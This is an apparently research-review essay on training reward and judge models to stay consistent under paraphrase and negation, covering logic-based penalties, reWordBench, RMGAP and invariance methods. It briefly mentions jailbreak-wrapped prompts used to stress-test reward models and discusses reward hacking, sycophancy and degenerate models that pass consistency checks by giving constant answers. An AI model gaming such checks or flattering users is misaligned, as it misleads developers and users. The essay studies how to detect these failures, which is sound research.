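*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies models that predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. A model that was 90% accurate on a standard test broke this rule in about 60% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one order.

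A rule like this is either satisfied or broken, which gives a training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the model. Li and colleagues therefore replace true and false with probabilities. If a statement has probability $a$, its negation has probability $1-a$, and "$a$ and $b$" becomes the product $ab$. With $c$ as the predicted probability of a contradiction, the rule about sentences $P$ and $H$ turns into the penalty

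$$|\log c(P,H)-\log c(H,P)|,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities match. A human label also fits this scheme, as a rule that the model should predict that label, and the resulting penalty is the ordinary training loss. Developers can therefore add labels and logical rules together, with a weight for each rule.

In one run, according to Li and colleagues' counts, the penalties cut violations of the contradiction rule from 60% to 24%, with almost no change in accuracy. But on the same unlabeled pairs, the share of "neutral" predictions rose from 60% to 84%. That may be an improvement, since the pairs came from randomly chosen sentences that mostly had little to do with each other. But predicting "neutral" is also an easy way to avoid contradictions, and without any labels the penalties can push every prediction to "neutral".

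Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, applied the idea to negated questions. They replaced words such as "larger" with "smaller", or added "not", and gave each new question the opposite answer. They also derived some questions by chaining causes and effects. The table shows how often a model's answers broke the rules on three datasets:

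| Dataset | Original training | With the new questions | With the new questions and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIQA | 12.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| QuaRel | 19.2% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
| HotpotQA | 65.2% | 6.3% | 7.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the new questions. The penalty helped noticeably on QuaRel, but on HotpotQA it made the answers slightly less consistent and less accurate.

Training on paraphrases that replaced single words did not reduce violations on WIQA (12.3%), though it did on QuaRel (14.5%). A developer therefore can't rely on paraphrases to teach a model about negation. REPAIR's results support this, since its judge handled negated questions better only after training on negated comparisons.

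### One objective for a reward model

For a reward model, a developer can add both kinds of penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the model scores two replies, A ("reporting the error") and B ("speaking privately"), to the question of which option is morally better. Let $g_+(w)$ be A's score minus B's when the case has wording $w$, and let $g_-(w)$ be the same difference when the question is which option is worse. With $w'$ as an equivalent wording, the combined objective is

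$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda_{\text{para}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g_+(w)-g_+(w'))^2\big]+\lambda_{\text{neg}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(g_+(w))+\sigma(g_-(w))-1)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and the two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

The preference loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$, fits the scores to people's labels. The paraphrase penalty grows with the difference in the score gap between wordings. The negation penalty uses the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its true negation should sum to 1. For a strict preference, "reporting is worse" is the negation of "reporting is better", so the penalty is zero when $g_-=-g_+$.

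After correction for order, the labeler in the nurse case picks reporting as better with probability 0.667 and as worse with probability 0.555. These probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.222, so a reward model that reproduced them would have a negation penalty of $(1.222-1)^2\approx0.05$.

"Should" and "should not" need a different penalty, because both statements can be false. If a model gives them probabilities $p$ and $p'$, the penalty should apply only when the sum exceeds 1, as in $\max(0,\,p+p'-1)^2$. The model would have to learn these probabilities from labels on single statements, because Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a statement is as likely to be true as false.

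The paraphrase penalty also compares gaps, because a difference in raw scores between wordings may be harmless. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, show both harmless and harmful differences in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. They had it score identical answers under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender, where neither should matter. Scores were about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person.

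Switching prompts raised the scores of answers that a model had written for the "white" prompt by 0.33, but raised the scores of answers written for the "black" prompt by only 0.15. The gap between the two groups therefore moved by 0.18, which could change which answer scores higher. If every answer had gained 0.24, no comparison between answers to the same prompt would have changed. A penalty on changes in the gap would apply to the 0.18 shift but not to a gain shared by all answers.

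Even a perfect paraphrase penalty doesn't remove bias in the labels. Suppose people favor reporting 75% of the time when the case uses the wording "report the error" and 65% of the time when it uses "file a report about the error". If the dataset has equal numbers of labels for both wordings, a strong penalty moves both predictions to 70%. If the dataset has labels only for "report the error", both predictions become 75%, so the effect of that wording carries over to the other.

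### Why the preference loss has to stay

A reward model that gives every answer the same score has zero paraphrase penalty, because all its gaps are zero, and zero negation penalty, because all its probabilities are 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score leaves both penalties unchanged. The preference loss rules out the constant model because that model's loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$ on every pair, however clear the label is.

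This protection is weakest for contested cases. If 90% of labels favor reporting, the best possible loss is 0.325, and ignoring the preference raises the loss by 0.368. If 55% favor reporting, the best possible loss is 0.688, and ignoring the preference raises the loss by only 0.005. Even a small paraphrase penalty could therefore erase a weak preference.

A partial collapse can also look like progress, because halving every score gap cuts the paraphrase penalty by three-quarters without changing which answer scores higher under any wording.

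In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) checked directly for collapse. They asked judge models whether a chatbot's reply broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. A reply that breaks one rule also violates the full set, but the judge models often found a violation when given a single rule and none when given all the rules together. Rewarding Gemma-4-31B for agreeing with its own earlier rule-by-rule verdicts cut this inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new scenarios.

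A judge that always answered "no violation" would have been perfectly consistent. The trained judge still used all three answers ("yes", "no" and "unsure"), and its verdicts on individual rules changed only 3.7% of the time, compared with 36.4% for verdicts on the whole set. This is good evidence that it did not collapse to a single answer, but the rule-by-rule verdicts used as the target could be wrong.

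### reWordBench

The main experiment on reworded inputs to reward models comes from Wu and colleagues. They built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, where each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The transformations fall into three groups:

- Controlled transformations use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, a random web address or a string like "and true is true".
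- Naturalistic transformations include paraphrases, typos, and repeated translation into Spanish and back.
- Targeted transformations apply to one kind of task. For example, they add the comment "# bad" to working code or wrap a harmful request in a known jailbreak prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on data altered by 28 transformations and found large drops in accuracy in models of every type and size. Of the seven that score answers directly, the one most accurate on the original data lost its lead under 18 of the transformations. Only a few of the transformations resemble the rewording of a moral case, and paraphrase and back-translation come closest.

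They then trained a more robust model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate answers to general questions. If $s$ is the human score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of that answer, the loss for each example is

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2,$$

with $\alpha=10$ in the main tests. They compared this with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another labeled example:

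$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2.$$

Augmentation trains the model to score the paraphrase close to the human score, while the penalty trains it to score the paraphrase close to its score for the original. If people gave an answer a 4 and the model gives both the original and the paraphrase a 3, augmentation adds an error of 1 for the paraphrase, but the penalty is zero.

Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the answers, because paraphrasing prompts gave worse results in early tests. This is an important limitation for moral labels, since the prompt normally describes the moral case.

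The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better answer first:

| Subset | Training | Original inputs | Transformed inputs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
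| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

On Chat, the penalty raised accuracy on transformed inputs by 4.3 points and lowered it on the originals by 3.1. Accuracy also rose on transformed inputs and fell on the originals for Chat Hard and Reasoning. This tradeoff may be a good one because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a high score on the original benchmark can partly reflect overfitting.

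Safety is the subset closest to moral judgment, though it mainly tests whether a model prefers refusals when they are appropriate. There, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on transformed inputs and by 5.7 points on the original inputs. The gap between the two shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy on the original inputs fell more. Wu and colleagues suggest that this happened because HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at safety. But as they note, it has none aimed at coding or arithmetic either, and the penalty helped with those.

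### Why a smaller drop can mislead

The drop is accuracy on the original task minus accuracy on the transformed one, so it shrinks whenever the model gets worse at the original task while its accuracy on the transformed task stays the same. A reward model that ranked answers at random would be right half the time on both tasks and have a drop of zero.

The drop in accuracy can also be smaller than the flip rate. If a paraphrase changes 10% of the model's verdicts from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the drop is zero but the flip rate is 20%.

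Accuracy on Safety paraphrases improved, though the overall Safety result doesn't show it. Subtracting the paraphrase drop from the original accuracy gives about 72.8% for standard training, 75.0% with the penalty and 77.4% with augmentation. So the penalty probably helped with paraphrases, the transformation most relevant to framing invariance, but simply labeling the paraphrases helped more. The overall loss of accuracy on transformed Safety inputs must come from the other transformations. On Chat Hard, the same calculation gives 64.0% for standard training and 60.0% with the penalty, so the penalty doesn't improve accuracy on paraphrases in every category.

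Wu and colleagues also tested whether the robust reward model led to better answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. In another test, they trained the language model on those answers picked by the reward model. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the robust reward model led to the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one.

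Length doesn't seem to explain this. When the two answers were within three tokens of each other in length, the robust model won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. With only 100 to 250 comparisons per setting, the 52% is compatible with no difference. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, which might have given the robust model an advantage. Still, the result suggests that the penalty did not just make the scores less informative, at least for general questions.

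### Moving only the less reliable score

The loss of accuracy on original inputs could come partly from the squared penalty, which pushes both gaps equally toward each other. Suppose a reward model gives a gap of 2 in the original wording and 1 in a paraphrase. The penalty pushes the original gap down as hard as it pushes the paraphrased gap up. If the labels support a gap of 2, the push on the original gap is in the wrong direction.

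In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) identify this problem in language models trained on several versions of a task. They choose a version with reliable feedback, such as a multiple-choice question, treat its performance as a fixed target, and apply the penalty only to the other versions. Across safety, moral reasoning and math, they report gains of 12.71% in accuracy over groups of related prompts and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

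These results are for models that write answers, not for reward models. The moral test also paired clear scenarios from MoralChoice with open-ended dilemmas, so it didn't measure whether a verdict stays the same when a scenario is reworded. A developer could adapt the method by holding $g_+(w)$ fixed in the paraphrase penalty and adjusting only $g_+(w')$. That makes sense if people labeled $w$ and a program wrote $w'$, but it would train the model to repeat any slant in the labeled wording across all the others.

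### Counterfactually invariant reward models

A score is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave the score the same. A paraphrase penalty is meant to achieve this with edited pairs, but some features are very hard to change on their own. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of shortening an answer from length 100 to length 50 without changing anything else.

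The paper therefore trains part of the reward model's representation to be statistically independent of a given feature, a weaker condition that needs no edited pairs. Under the paper's causal assumptions, counterfactual invariance to the feature requires this independence, but the paper notes that independence doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose one wording adds 1 to the gap in half of all moral cases and subtracts 1 in the other half. The overall distribution of scores could look the same under both wordings, even though every gap had changed.

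*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that divides its internal representation into two parts. One part predicts preferences, and training removes information about reward from the other. The model also has to reconstruct its input representation, which guards against collapse by penalizing lost information. The paper tests invariance to answer length and to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Sycophancy is relevant to moral advice, but neither test covers equivalent wordings of a moral case.

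### Ranking consistency in RMGAP

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models and judges on reworded prompts. Each of the 1,097 items has four answers in different styles, and each answer has a prompt for which it is the best reply. For example, a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting court documents, and a casual explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Every prompt comes in three equivalent wordings. A model counts as consistent on a prompt only if it ranks all four answers in the same order under all three.

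| Model | Correct pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking in all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring each answer | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

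Skywork's ranking changed for about 42% of prompts, but this overstates the practical effect, because swapping the two worst answers counts as much as changing the top answer. Random rankings would match all three times on about 0.2% of prompts ($1/24^2$).

Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each ranking, so the low figures for models that rank all four answers together may reflect order effects and noise as well as wording. The models that scored each answer separately used whole numbers from 1 to 10, which produces ties. A model that gave every answer a 5 would look perfectly consistent but get no pairs right, since the accuracy measure counts ties as errors.

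RMGAP provides little evidence about moral verdicts because its Safety prompts are harmless, its answers contain no refusals, and the correct choice depends on style. But its design is useful. It includes both rewordings that should leave the ranking unchanged and requests that should change it, so a model can't do well on both by ignoring the prompt.

### The gap in the evidence on negation

A limited search found no reward model trained with a negation penalty. The closest result was *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which trains language models on negated prompts. One method it tests lowers the probability of the answer to the original question, and another trains the model to prefer a specific alternative answer.

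The choice between these methods would matter for moral questions. Learning that an act is not required doesn't settle whether it is optional or forbidden, so a model also needs examples of the correct alternative. With only two options and a strict preference, a developer can generate the alternative by reversing the label.

None of the studies above trains a reward model on reworded moral cases, so the combined objective is an untested proposal for moral labels. Asai and Hajishirzi's results suggest starting with labeled negations and paraphrases, then adding a consistency penalty only if it improves the results further. Asai and Hajishirzi also turned on the penalty only after some ordinary training, because a model's early predictions may be too inaccurate for consistency to help.

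### Testing for lost sensitivity

A reward model can become more stable by paying less attention to the case. To detect this, a developer needs small edits that *should* change the verdict, alongside rewordings that pass the equivalence test. In the nurse case, these could include:

| Edit | What should happen to the gap in favor of reporting |
|---|---|
| "a harmless error" becomes "a harmful error" | It should rise |
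| "reports lead to safer procedures" becomes "reports do not lead to safer procedures" | It should fall |
| The case now says that the colleague has already reported the error | It should fall |
| "report the error" becomes "file a report about the error" | It should stay the same |

Edits that change the meaning, such as negation, should change as few words as possible, and some of the paraphrases that preserve the meaning should change many. Otherwise, a model could pass by reacting only to how much of the text changed.

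Checking the direction of the change is especially useful for contested cases. People may disagree about whether the nurse should report a harmless error, but nearly all would agree that harm to the patient strengthens the case for reporting. The developer can therefore test the reward model's sensitivity to such changes without deciding which option is right.

The effect of paraphrases on the score gap needs to be compared with the effect of meaningful edits, because a penalty may shrink all the gaps. Suppose meaningful edits move the gap by 1.2 on average and paraphrases by 0.4 before the penalty, and by 0.3 and 0.1 afterward. The model looks four times as stable under paraphrase, but meaningful edits still have only three times the effect of paraphrases. The penalty has changed the scale of the scores without making the model any better at telling the two kinds of edit apart.

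For clear cases, where an edit should reverse the winner, the developer can subtract one flip rate from another:

$$D=P(\text{flip}\mid\text{the verdict should change})-P(\text{flip}\mid\text{it should not}).$$

A constant model and one that chooses at random both have $D = 0$, and a perfect model has $D = 1$. If training lowers the flip rate from 20% to 10% on paraphrases but from 80% to 60% on meaningful edits, $D$ falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the model is less useful even though it is more consistent. A perfect model with all its verdicts reversed would also have $D = 1$, so the developer should report how often the model is right both before and after the edit.

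Demir and colleagues built a similar mix of cases for race and gender, with 1,737 pairs of prompts where the answer should stay the same, 379 where it should change (such as requests for notable male or female filmmakers) and 466 where either is acceptable. When they trained a language model on all three kinds, they applied their consistency method only to pairs where the answer should stay the same. The model's answers stayed as good as before on pairs where the answer should change, while ordinary training made them worse.

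They also found that too strong a consistency term can be harmful. When they trained only on pairs where the answer should stay the same, the strongest setting reduced bias on one test but lowered the reward, accuracy on another fairness test, and ratings for open-ended answers. For moral comparisons, a developer could try several values of $\lambda_{\text{para}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ and keep the one that improves accuracy on reworded cases without lowering $D$.

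All versions of a case should go in either the training data or the test data, not both, so that the model can't pass the test by remembering a case. The test should also use forms of negation that never appeared in training, such as "which is more harmful?"
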